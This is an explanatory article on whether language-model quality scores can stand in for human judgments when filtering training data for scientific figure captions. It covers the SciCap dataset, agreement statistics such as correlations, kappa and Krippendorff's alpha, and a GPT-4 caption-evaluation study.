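# Language-model quality scores as training labels: how well they agree with human judges of scientific figure captions

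## What does it mean to use a language model's score as a training label?

A training label is the answer that a machine-learning system treats as correct while it learns. It might be the word "cat" for a photograph, or a number for the quality of a text. People have usually supplied these labels, but researchers now also get them from large language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Researchers ask such a model to score the quality of a text, then use the score to train another model or to choose training data, as though a competent reader had given it.

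Whether that substitution is sound depends on how well the scores match human readers' opinions. Scientific figure captions are convenient for studying this because published papers cover every step, from having people rank captions to filtering a training set.

### Captions and the SciCap collection

A caption is the short text that accompanies a chart or diagram. It tells the reader what the chart plots, and a good caption also explains what to notice, often with some context from the body of the paper. *SciCap* (Hsu, Giles and Huang, 2021) gives "Results of Experiment A." as an example of a caption too generic to do this. It also mentions blind readers, who need software to describe the figure in words.

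Their paper introduced SciCap, a collection of real figures with the captions their authors wrote. They extracted about 2.17 million figures from 295,028 computer-science and machine-learning papers on arXiv, a public repository of research papers. A classifier picked out 416,804 graph plots, and they kept the 133,543 with a single panel. For a public competition in 2023, the organisers enlarged the collection to 476,389 single-panel figures from eight fields and five figure types, as Hsu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Multimodal Models Solve Caption Generation for Scientific Figures?* Each training record holds the image, the author's caption, the figure type, any text that software could read from the image, and the figure-mentioning paragraphs, which are those in the paper that refer to the figure by number.

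*Summaries as Captions* (Huang, Nenkova and colleagues, 2023) found that about 75% of the words in captions, not counting punctuation and very common words, had a counterpart in those paragraphs. A caption is largely a summary of what the paper says about the figure elsewhere, so anyone who has the paragraphs can form some idea of what the caption should contain. For nearly a fifth of the figures in the original SciCap, however, the software found no such paragraph.

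A caption generator is trained with the author's caption as its label, so if authors write poor captions, it learns to write poor captions. How often authors do so is less certain than the usual citation suggests. Huang and colleagues sampled 438 captions of line charts from computational-linguistics papers, removed 39 because of extraction or classification errors, and rated the other 399 on a five-point scale for whether the caption helped them understand the figure's message. They rated 184 as helpful and counted the other 215, or 53.88%, as unhelpful, including every caption they rated "neutral".

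The raters were coauthors of the paper, though *Five Years of SCICAP* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by the team behind the collection, describes them as PhD students. Both descriptions may be true, but either way the raters had a stake in showing that captions need improvement. A sample of 399 also carries a sampling error of about plus or minus five percentage points. The finding supports the claim that roughly half the line-chart captions in one subfield did not clearly help expert readers, but not the broader claim, repeated in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Caption Generation in Scientific Documents* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), that over half of all captions in arXiv papers are unhelpful. Even the narrower claim is a problem for anyone who wants to train on these captions as they stand.

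### Why word overlap cannot sort the captions

The obvious remedy is to keep only the good captions, which requires a way to identify them. BLEU and ROUGE, the standard automatic measures of generated text, don't help here, because both count the word sequences that a candidate text shares with a reference text. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU-4 computes the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares and penalizes candidates that are too short. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and shared pairs, while ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

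In caption research, the reference is normally the author's own caption. An author's caption compared with itself gets a perfect score, however bad it is, so the measures can't be used to choose which author-written captions to include in the training set.

They also give misleading results when researchers use them to grade machine-written captions. For example, a line chart might compare two programs for tagging parts of speech, with the author's caption "Accuracy against training size." A more useful caption would be "The pre-trained tagger is more accurate below about 20,000 training sentences; above that the two taggers perform alike." It shares only the word "training" with the author's caption, and no two consecutive words, so its ROUGE-2 and BLEU-4 scores are zero. The caption "Accuracy against training time" misdescribes the chart but shares three of the author's four words, in the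 same order.

Real comparisons show the same thing. In their account of the 2023 competition, Hsu and colleagues report that three professional editors of technical writing preferred captions by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to those of every competing system and to the papers' original captions. On computer-science figures, GPT-4V had a BLEU-4 score of .017, while Pegasus, a summarisation model fine-tuned on SciCap, had .118. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the system whose captions three computer-vision experts most often chose as best had the lowest ROUGE-L score of the five compared. Length may explain part of these preferences, since GPT-4V's captions were more than twice as long as those of Pegasus and readers tend to prefer longer captions. But length cannot explain why most of the models tested by Huang and colleagues in *Summaries as Captions* scored higher against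 unhelpful author captions than against helpful ones.

In *Personalized Scientific Figure Caption Generation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer the explanation that when the author's caption is vague or incomplete, a more informative caption necessarily overlaps with it less. When they steered their generator towards the highest quality for figures with the worst author captions, its average quality score rose from 3.41 to 3.74 and its overlap with the author captions (ROUGE-L) fell from .498 to .469. The quality scores came from a model rather than readers, so the experiment illustrates the explanation but doesn't quite prove it.

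Researchers who lack a better measure of caption quality can use length. Huang and colleagues trained one of their models only on captions of 30 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left 27,224 of 86,825 training examples. But length is a crude measure of quality. In their own ratings, a caption's helpfulness had a correlation of 0.38 with its length and 0.69 with whether it stated the figure's main message, where 1 is a perfect match.

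### Why experts cannot rate them all

People who know the field could sort the captions better, but there are too many for them to judge. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions*, paid doctoral students $20 an hour to rank captions in batches of ten figures with six captions each. Each batch took between half an hour and an hour. The whole study, which also employed undergraduates, covered 3,600 captions, took a few months and cost over $3,300.

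At that pace, rating each of the 476,389 captions in the enlarged SciCap once would take at least about 4,000 hours. It could take as many as 48,000 hours if raters spend most of their time understanding the figure, because each caption comes with a new one. The wages would total between $80,000 and $950,000.

Rating captions takes expertise as well as money. Huang and colleagues point out in their retrospective that general online crowd workers cannot assess captions in physics or electrical engineering, and that even researchers in language processing are often unqualified outside their own subfield. Rating all of SciCap would require willing specialists in eight fields.

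### One caption's way through the filter

From here on, a judge is a large language model prompted to score the quality of a text. In the GPT-4 study, Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a caption and the paragraphs that mention the figure, and asked it to rate from 1 to 6 how well the caption could help readers understand the important information. This method needs no reference caption, so it avoids the main defect of BLEU and ROUGE. GPT-4's scores agreed moderately with the doctoral students' rankings on the 3,600 captions, known as SciCap-Eval.

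Suppose a filter built on such scores processes the invented caption "Accuracy against training size." The judge receives it with a paragraph explaining that the pre-trained tagger is more accurate than the other tagger up to about 20,000 sentences, after which the two are equally accurate. The caption mentions neither finding, and the judge gives it a 2, which is the judge score.

The researchers collect only a few thousand scores this way, because running every caption in the collection through a large commercial model would be expensive. They then fine-tune a smaller model on the scores, which means they take a model that has already been through general training and train it further on examples of one particular task. For the tagger figure, the small model receives the caption with its context and produces a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to move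 that number closer to 2. The judge's score is now a label, because the procedure treats 2 as the correct answer even if a reader of the paper might have disagreed. Training on all the examples produces a distilled scorer, a small model that imitates the judge and costs little enough to run on every caption.

The distilled scorer now rates the whole training set. It may well give the tagger caption a 3, because it isn't guaranteed to match the judge's score exactly, even for a caption it trained on. The filter threshold is the lowest score a caption can have and stay in the training set. A threshold of 4 would remove this caption, but a threshold of 3 would keep it, even though the judge's own score would have ruled it out. The two 2025 papers by Kim, Lee and colleagues used different thresholds, 5 and 3.

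Finally, the researchers fine-tune the caption generator, using the remaining author-written captions as labels. In the simplest version of the procedure, the generator never receives the scores, so a caption that barely passed counts as much as one with a 6. A scoring error therefore matters only if it moves a caption across the threshold, and for a caption at the threshold, an error of one point is enough to change whether the generator trains on it.

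The organisers of the 2023 competition used judge scores more cautiously, to assemble a set of good captions for testing. They had GPT-4 score 1,000 captions, discarded those below 5, and checked the remaining 769 by hand, keeping 460. They may have applied a stricter standard than usefulness to a reader, so GPT-4's scores were not necessarily wrong for all 309 captions they rejected. But the training procedure described above has no manual check, so captions like these would be used to train the generator.

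### Four questions about the scores

Saying that a filter of this kind "works" or "has been validated" can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the judge agrees with people, that people agree with one another, that the distilled scorer agrees with the judge, or that filtering improves the final model.

To learn whether a language model's scores agree with people's judgments, researchers need human ratings and model scores for the same captions. They also have to specify which people. A specialist may want a caption to name the exact methods in the chart, while a newcomer wants the conclusion, so scores that match one reader's ratings may not match the other's.

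Agreement among people is how closely two or more human raters match each other. It sets a human ceiling, the level against which we interpret the judge's own agreement with people. If two doctoral students in the same field rank the same six captions differently, no judge can match both, and a middling result for the judge may be close to the best possible. Their disagreement may equally mean that the human ratings are too inconsistent to serve as a standard.

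Agreement between the distilled scorer and the judge measures how well the scorer copies the judge, faults included. If the judge overrates long captions, for instance, a good copy will overrate them too. The scorer's agreement with people also can't be calculated from its agreement with the judge and the judge's agreement with people. If a judge and a doctoral student make the same keep-or-drop decision on 70 captions out of 100, and the scorer makes the same decision as the judge on 80, the scorer and the student could agree on anywhere from 50 to 90. They would agree on 90 if the scorer departed from the judge only on captions where the judge and the student disagreed, and on 50 if it departed only where they agreed. Finding the actual figure requires comparing the scorer with people directly.

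Agreement with human judges doesn't show whether filtering improves the final model. To find that out, researchers have to train one caption generator on the filtered captions and another on the unfiltered ones, then have readers compare the results. A third generator, trained on a random selection the same size as the filtered set, would help separate the effect of better examples from the effect of fewer examples. Even an accurate filter can make the generator worse if the remaining captions are too few or too similar. A crude filter can be good enough if the worst captions were causing most of the harm. If the same judge selects the training captions and scores the generated ones, a higher score means that the generator has moved towards what that judge rates highly, and readers may or may not find those captions more useful.

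## How is agreement between a model and human raters measured?

A model and human raters can agree by ranking captions in the same order or by giving each caption the same score. A model can rank captions exactly as people do without matching any of their scores. The ranking is enough to pick the best of six captions for a figure, but a filter compares each score with a fixed threshold, so it depends on the scores too.

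An invented example can illustrate all the usual statistics. People score ten captions from 1 to 6, giving them 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The model judge scores every caption one point higher, giving them 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. The only difference is leniency, a judge's tendency to score higher than human raters do on the same scale.

### Correlations and the order of the captions

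Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = covariance of the two raters' scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

The covariance is the average, across all captions, of each caption's distance from the first rater's average multiplied by its distance from the second rater's average. Dividing by the standard deviations, which measure how widely each rater's scores spread, keeps r between −1 and 1. In the example, people average 3 and the judge averages 4, but each of the ten captions is equally far above or below both averages, so r is 1.0. The judge's extra point does not affect r because the formula uses only distances from each rater's own average. r would still be 1.0 if the judge's scores covered half the range, as long as the spacing stayed even.

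Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Captions with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the two captions that people scored 1 both get rank 1.5. Where there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same result:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of captions. The judge's ranks in the example are identical to the human ones, so ρ is also 1.0.

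Kendall's correlation works on pairs of captions. A pair is concordant if both raters prefer the same caption and discordant if they prefer different ones. The usual version, tau-b, adjusts for ties:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs the first rater doesn't tie × pairs the second rater doesn't tie)

Ten captions make 45 pairs. The human raters and the model judge tie the same five pairs and order the other 40 the same way, so Kendall's τ is 40/40, or 1.0.

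Kendall's τ is the easiest of the three measures to explain. Without ties, it means that the raters order a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs the same way. A τ of 0.40 therefore means that they agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This interpretation doesn't hold when there are ties. Suppose a doctoral student ranks six captions from best to worst, and a judge gives the top two a 5, the middle two a 4 and the bottom two a 3. The judge never reverses a pair, yet τ is only 0.89 because the judge gives equal scores to captions that the student ranks differently.

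Spearman's and Kendall's values for the same data can differ considerably. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, cite a rule of thumb that Spearman's is about one and a half times Kendall's over most of the range. A Spearman value of 0.60 in one study and a Kendall value of 0.40 in another may therefore describe about the same agreement. But the ratio depends on the kind of error. If a judge ranks six captions correctly except for swapping first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth, Kendall's value is 0.60 and Spearman's is 0.83. If it moves the best caption to the bottom and leaves the others in order, Kendall's is 0.33 and Spearman's is only 0.14, because Spearman's squares the rank differences and so gives a large misplacement more weight.

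When a judge's rank correlation with people is 1.0 and the ties match, as in the ten-caption example, some threshold on the judge's scale selects exactly the captions that people would select. The judge in that example scores a point too high, so if people would keep every caption they rate 3 or above, the right threshold for the judge is 4. A filter's designer can't work out that threshold from the correlation, because it would be the same for a judge who scored a point too low.

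### Distance on the scale

The simplest way to see the extra point is to subtract. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human score, ignoring its direction:

MAE = average of |judge score − human score|

The mean absolute error in the example is 1.0, in the same units as the scale. The average signed gap is +1.0, and the positive sign shows that the judge is lenient. A judge that scored half the captions one point too high and the other half one point too low would have the same mean absolute error but an average signed gap of zero.

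Some researchers instead report the share of scores within one point of the human score. Here that share is 100%, although the judge got no score exactly right. This standard is also generous on a six-point scale, since two raters picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would land within one point of each other 44% of the time. If human scores cluster around the middle, a judge that ignored the captions and always answered 3 could do very well by both measures, because neither adjusts for the agreement such a judge would reach.

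### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa makes that allowance for exact matches:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of captions to which both raters give the same score. Pe is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned scores at random but used each score as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

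In the example, the judge and the people never give a caption the same score, so Po is 0. Each side gives each of its five scores to a fifth of the captions, and both use 2, 3, 4 and 5, so Pe is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. Kappa is therefore −0.16/0.84, or −0.19, even though the three correlations computed from the same twenty scores are all 1.0.

That verdict seems too harsh for a judge that is always exactly one point off. The reason is that kappa gives no credit for a near miss: a 2 where people gave a 1 counts the same as a 6. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, therefore proposed weighting disagreements by their gravity while keeping the correction for chance:

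κw = 1 − (average weighted disagreement observed) / (average weighted disagreement under chance)

Weighted kappa with linear weights counts a disagreement between scores i and j as |i − j|. With quadratic weights it counts as (i − j)², so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Ordinary kappa is the special case in which every disagreement counts as 1.

In the example, every gap is one point, so the observed disagreement is 1 whether or not the gaps are squared. The disagreement expected by chance is calculated by pairing each of the five scores people use with each of the five the judge uses. The 25 gaps average 1.8 points, and their squares average 5. Linear weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.44, and quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. The quadratic version is higher because squaring gives more weight to the large gaps that chance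 would produce, which makes a constant one-point error small by comparison.

So the choice of weights moves the result from 0.44 to 0.80, and nothing in the captions dictates that choice. Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, attributes the popularity of quadratic weights to a single argument, which Fleiss and Cohen made in 1973. They showed that in large samples quadratic weighted kappa equals an intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from differences between the things rated rather than from the raters. A formula that de Raadt and colleagues give makes the connection visible:

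κq = 2 × covariance / (variance of rater 1 + variance of rater 2 + n/(n − 1) × (difference between the raters' averages)²)

For the ten captions, the covariance and both variances are 2.22 and the averages differ by 1, which gives 4.44/(4.44 + 1.11) = 0.80. The 1.11 in the denominator lowers the result because the judge is lenient. Without it, the formula becomes a different intraclass correlation, which ignores any gap between the raters' averages and equals 1.0 here. Warrens treats the two intraclass correlations as equal in large samples, which holds only if the raters have the same average. If the judge always scores a point high, adding more captions of the same kind would leave the first at about 0.80 and the second at 1.0.

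Warrens finds it peculiar that a whole field standardised on quadratic weights for this one reason, and suggests that researchers with ordered categories could use Spearman's correlation instead of weighted kappa. Spearman's correlation would be worse for a filter because, unlike weighted kappa, it does not penalise leniency.

De Raadt and colleagues also tested how much the choice of coefficient matters in practice. They simulated two raters scoring 200 items on a five-point scale, 10,000 times under each of eight conditions, and compared the coefficients on two real datasets. They concluded that, for their data, the choice between quadratic weighted kappa and any of four correlations hardly mattered. That is reassuring for human raters with similar habits, but the largest difference they simulated between the raters' averages was half a standard deviation, measured on the underlying scores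 before rounding. Even at that difference, when the correlation was strong, quadratic kappa and Pearson's correlation differed by more than 0.10 in 800 of the 10,000 runs. The lenient judge in the ten-caption example scores about 0.7 standard deviations too high, and the two coefficients differ by 0.20.

Krippendorff's alpha is a broader relative of kappa:

α = 1 − Do/De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between scores for the same item and De is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from all the scores combined. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that the formula works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits projects where different people rated different captions. The researcher also chooses how to measure the difference between two scores. The nominal version treats all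 mismatches alike, the interval version squares the gap, and the ordinal version measures the gap by how many of the scores given lie between the two values. One of Krippendorff's worked examples has four observers and twelve items, with seven of the 48 possible scores missing. Its alpha is 0.743 in the nominal version, 0.815 in the ordinal and 0.849 in the interval.

For the ten captions, nominal alpha is −0.16, ordinal alpha is 0.81 and interval alpha is 0.79. Because the versions can differ this much, a reported alpha is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version used.

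### When nearly all the scores are the same

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, the same raw agreement can produce different kappas depending on how many captions are kept. Suppose people and a model each decide whether to keep or drop 100 captions, and they agree on 90. If both keep 50 and drop 50, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If both keep 90 and drop 10, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is only 0.44.

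A much more extreme case comes from *Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark that tests how well models answer questions about scientific diagrams. A program first marks each answer with fixed matching rules and passes the doubtful cases to a language model. To check the marking, three graduate students independently labelled 200 answers, and the benchmark's developers compared the majority label with the automatic one. The rules had settled 130 of these answers, and on those the automatic and majority labels differed only once, giving 99.2% agreement but a kappa of 0.000.

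With one disagreement in 130 answers, kappa can be exactly zero only if one side gave every answer the same label. Suppose one side marked all 130 correct and the other marked 129 correct. Observed agreement (Po) is then 129/130, and the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 1 × 129/130. Since the two are equal, kappa is zero.

Bo and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappa to extreme label skew rather than poor agreement, and the marks did almost all match the students'. The value is still informative, because a marker that called every answer correct without reading it would have matched the students on at least 129 of the 130 answers. Since the students judged at most one of these answers to be wrong, this subset can't show whether the rules catch wrong answers. The 70 answers that the language model marked are better evidence, although raw agreement on them was lower, at 94.3%, with a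 kappa of 0.839. For all 200 answers, raw agreement was 97.5% and kappa was 0.937.

Caption filters can have the same problem. If people would keep 95 of 100 captions, a judge that keeps all 100 agrees with them on 95% of decisions but filters nothing out. Raw agreement and kappa together describe the agreement fairly well, but the counts of each combination (both keep, both drop, only the judge keeps, only people keep) describe it better. Correlations have a related weakness, since they tend to fall when the captions differ little in quality.

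### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Papers often describe a coefficient in words, nearly always using terms that go back to *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). It labels kappa values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary", but they needed consistent terms for one example, in which two neurologists had reviewed the same patients' records for multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same one of four categories for only 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, partly because one diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 patients and the other in 44. Kappa for those ratings is 0.21, at the border between slight and fair.

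The derivation of kappa does not connect 0.61 with a level of agreement that is good enough for any particular purpose. The labels are also the same whichever kappa a researcher calculates. For the ten captions, agreement is poor by ordinary kappa, moderate with linear weights and substantial with quadratic weights. Kappa rises in the same order for real ratings, but by less. De Raadt and colleagues give the scores of two observers who rated one teacher on 35 items. The three kappas for these scores are 0.61, 0.68 and 0.77, and Pearson's correlation is 0.83. That correlation would be "almost perfect" by the kappa labels, although Landis and Koch never proposed applying them to correlations.

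A comparison with human raters on the same task is more informative. *Who Annotates in NLP?*, by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), used a language model to extract details from research papers about how people had labelled data. The model's agreement with a checked set of answers was an alpha of 0.606, against 0.585 between the human annotators. Under the 1977 labels, with rounding, the model's agreement would be "substantial" and the humans' "moderate", which exaggerates a gap of 0.02. The model was also scored against labels that annotators had discussed and settled, while the human figure compares individuals before any discussion. Settled labels should contain fewer mistakes, which gives the model a small advantage.

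Many papers don't report enough information to make such a comparison. Kunilovskaya and colleagues applied their method to 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that agreement values were often missing, especially where people had evaluated model output.

### Errors near the threshold

With a filter threshold of 3, people would keep six of the ten captions. The judge would keep eight, because it gives a 3 to the two captions that people scored 2. A quarter of the filtered set is then below the human standard, even though all three correlations are perfect and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80. With a threshold of 5, people would keep two captions and the judge would keep four, so half of the filtered set is below standard, even though the scores and coefficients are the same as before.

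Errors other than leniency can also cause this. In the table below, Judge A is the lenient judge. Judges B and C each score six captions exactly as people do, but B confuses the 2s with the 3s and C confuses the 4s with the 5s.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 4, 4 |
| Pearson's and Spearman's correlations | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
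| Kendall's correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.789 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Scores within one point | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Captions kept at a threshold of 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Kept, but below the human standard | 2 | 2 | 0 |
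| Dropped, but good enough for people | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Judges B and C have the same value on every coefficient, but they select different captions. At a threshold of 3, Judge C reproduces the human selection exactly, while a third of the captions Judge B keeps are ones the human raters would reject, and it drops two they would keep. Judge B also does worse than Judge A at this threshold, despite a higher quadratic kappa and less than half the mean absolute error. At a threshold of 5, Judge B does better than Judge C, picking the same two captions as the human raters, while Judge C picks two that they scored 4. Both thresholds are realistic, since the two caption-filtering papers by Kim and colleagues used 5 and 3.

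The coefficients can't separate B from C because each combines errors from the whole scale. Warrens showed in 2011 that linear weighted kappa is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas from splitting the scale in two at each possible point. A filter uses only one of these splits. For Judge A, the keep-or-drop kappas at thresholds 2 to 6 are 0, 0.55, 0.62, 0.55 and 0, and their weighted average is the 0.44 in the table.

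Kappa calculated on the keep-or-drop decisions does separate the three judges (0.55, 0.17 and 1.00 at a threshold of 3), but it combines two errors with different consequences. Keeping a bad caption gives the caption generator a bad example to imitate, while dropping a good one only makes the training set smaller, which may hardly matter in a collection of hundreds of thousands. The most useful measures for a filter are therefore the share of kept captions that people would have rejected and the share of good captions lost, both at the threshold used. Calculating them requires human scores on the same scale as the judge's, or at least human keep-or-drop decisions. Rankings alone, such as those Hsu and colleagues collected from doctoral students, aren't enough, because the best of six captions may still be bad.

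## How closely did GPT-4's caption scores match doctoral students' rankings?

In 2023 Hsu and colleagues compared GPT-4's caption scores with doctoral students' rankings and found a Pearson correlation of 0.501. This comparison is the main evidence that a language model can judge scientific captions, though the rankings can't be used to set a filter threshold. Later work often rounds the correlation to 0.5, as Kim and colleagues do in their paper on combining several models to write captions.

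Newer models have since replaced the ones in that comparison. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, one 2023 version of GPT-4 shut down on March 26, 2026, and the other was due to follow on October 23, together with GPT-3.5. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either model among its upcoming shutdowns. Researchers therefore can't simply repeat the original scoring, but anyone can test a newer judge on the captions and human judgments, which are public.

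### Six captions for each figure

Hsu and colleagues drew 600 single-panel figures at random from SciCap, 200 each from computer vision, language processing and human-computer interaction. Most were line charts. Each figure had six captions: the original from its paper and five generated by systems that predate today's large language models. Three of these systems were versions of Pegasus, a summarisation model. The first used the paragraphs that mention the figure, the second used those paragraphs plus text that software read from the image, and the third used only the image text. The other two systems were TrOCR, a model that turns images into text, and a program that filled in templates with the names of the axes.

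Fifteen doctoral students, none of them coauthors, each ranked the six captions for each of 40 figures from their own field by how much they helped in understanding the figure. Two more students ranked one batch as a check, and their Kendall correlation with each other was 0.427. Only one student ranked each of the other figures. In a short survey afterwards, most of the students said they had put accuracy first, but some had looked for a good summary of the image and others for the amount of information. A single ranking per figure can't average out these preferences, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors may only be disagreements with one student's taste.

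Twenty undergraduates, mostly in informatics and computer science, judged the same captions. The researchers found that ranking six captions was too difficult and slow for the students, so they asked whether each caption helped them understand the figure. The students could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Hsu and colleagues say in one place that each student rated 20 batches of 30 items, and in another that each rated five. That would make 12,000 or 3,000 ratings, and neither total matches the 3,600 expected if each of the 3,600 captions received one undergraduate rating.

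The undergraduates also marked errors, such as an incomplete image or a figure that wasn't a line chart. The researchers dropped the 441 captions with at least one error, which left 3,159. Some figures must have kept only part of their ranking. Whether a figure is a line chart doesn't depend on its caption, so that mark should have applied to all six of a figure's captions or to none, but the students gave it to 101 captions, which isn't a multiple of six. The most common mark, on 242 captions, was for errors in extracting the caption from the PDF. The question was worded as if every caption had been extracted, so students may have used this mark for garbled machine-written captions too. If they did, the cleaning removed some of the worst captions, which are presumably the easiest for a judge to spot.

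### What GPT-4 had to go on

Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-4 one caption at a time, along with the paragraphs that mentioned its figure, and asked it to score the caption's usefulness to readers from 1 to 6 and explain the score. GPT-4 never received the image, so its scores in effect measured how well the caption summarised the paper's discussion of the figure.

A second version of the prompt added three captions that the doctoral students had ranked highest and three they had ranked lowest, as examples of good and bad captions. This gave GPT-4 a little information about the preferences of the students whose rankings it had to match.

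Hsu and colleagues also tried a less direct method. The model first read the paragraphs and wrote up to five questions that a suitable caption should answer. It then checked whether the caption answered each one, and the score was the share of questions answered. One variant used open questions and the other used yes-or-no questions.

For the comparison, the researchers reversed the rankings so that the best caption for a figure counted as 6 and the worst as 1. When they could not find a score in a model's output, they entered a 1. This rule penalizes a model that assesses captions sensibly but doesn't follow the requested format, and it may partly explain the weakest models' poor results.

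### The correlations

The table shows each judge's correlation with the doctoral students' rankings. GPT-3.5 was GPT-4's predecessor, LLaMA 2 and Falcon are models anyone can download, and SciBERT is a much smaller model trained on scientific papers.

| Judge | Pearson | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.531 | 0.429 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.501 | 0.401 | 0.491 |
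| GPT-4, yes-or-no questions | 0.357 | 0.334 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4, open questions | 0.283 | 0.270 | 0.315 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.462 | 0.371 | 0.462 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.465 | 0.370 | 0.462 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, with examples | 0.424 | 0.353 | 0.430 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, no examples | 0.407 | 0.342 | 0.413 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned on doctoral rankings | 0.372 | 0.308 | 0.379 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned on undergraduate ratings | 0.329 | 0.290 | 0.329 |
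| Undergraduates | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.221 |
| Falcon 40B, no examples | 0.169 | 0.137 | 0.167 |
| Falcon 7B, no examples | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.055 |

A Pearson correlation of 0.501 means that a linear fit to GPT-4's scores explains a quarter of the variation in the students' ranks. The sampling error would be about plus or minus 0.03 if the 3,159 captions were independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because captions for the same figure share one ranking and all the rankings come from 15 people. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is only 0.036 and the gain from adding examples only 0.030, so neither is strong evidence of a real difference. Both OpenAI models are much more clearly ahead of Falcon.

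The question method did worse than asking for a score directly. Hsu and colleagues suspect that answering questions is only part of what makes a caption helpful. The method also gives every question the same weight, so a caption that answers the one question readers care about but does not answer four minor ones scores 20%. With yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, whose Pearson correlation was 0.365.

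These correlations are modest compared with those reported in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between 0.40 and 0.94, with a median of 0.69, in 13 studies that compared model judges with medical experts. But those studies differ in their tasks and models, and the caption study used forced rankings, which make a high correlation harder to reach however good the judge is.

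### The part the paragraphs played

To find out how much GPT-4 relied on the paragraphs, the researchers ran it again with different amounts of context. With all the figure-mentioning paragraphs, the Kendall correlation was 0.399. With only the first paragraph it was 0.392, so most of the context was dispensable. With the caption alone it fell to 0.125, and Pearson's correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.158. (The main experiment had given 0.501 with what appears to be the same input, so a difference of one or two hundredths between runs means little.)

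GPT-4 clearly wasn't just rewarding fluent English, because it could have done that without the paragraphs. But it could have matched much of the students' ranking without understanding what readers need, just by checking whether each caption resembled the paragraphs. Two of the Pegasus versions had produced their captions by summarising those same paragraphs, and the paper's authors had written both the paragraphs and their own caption. The other three systems had no access to the paragraphs.

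By a rough calculation, a judge could match GPT-4's correlation with the doctoral students just by identifying which captions came from sources with access to the paragraphs. Suppose the judge gives one score to those three captions and a lower score to the other three. If the students always ranked the first group in the top half, the judge's Pearson correlation with them would be 0.88. If about 78% of those captions landed in the top half, the correlation would be 0.50, the same as GPT-4's. Hsu and colleagues don't report each system's average rank, so the actual percentage is unknown. They also didn't test a simple measure of word overlap between caption and paragraphs, which would have been the natural baseline.

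At least two of the systems that didn't use the paragraphs were weak. In *Summaries as Captions*, the source of most of the machine-written captions, Huang and colleagues compared each system's ROUGE-2 score with that of randomly chosen text of the same length from the paragraphs. The Pegasus version that used only image text scored about half as well as the random text. Crowd workers chose the caption from TrOCR, which was designed to read text in images, as the worst of four for 41 of 90 figures, about twice as often as any of the other three. The template captions were dull but unlikely to be wrong about the axes, and the doctoral students may have ranked some of them fairly high.

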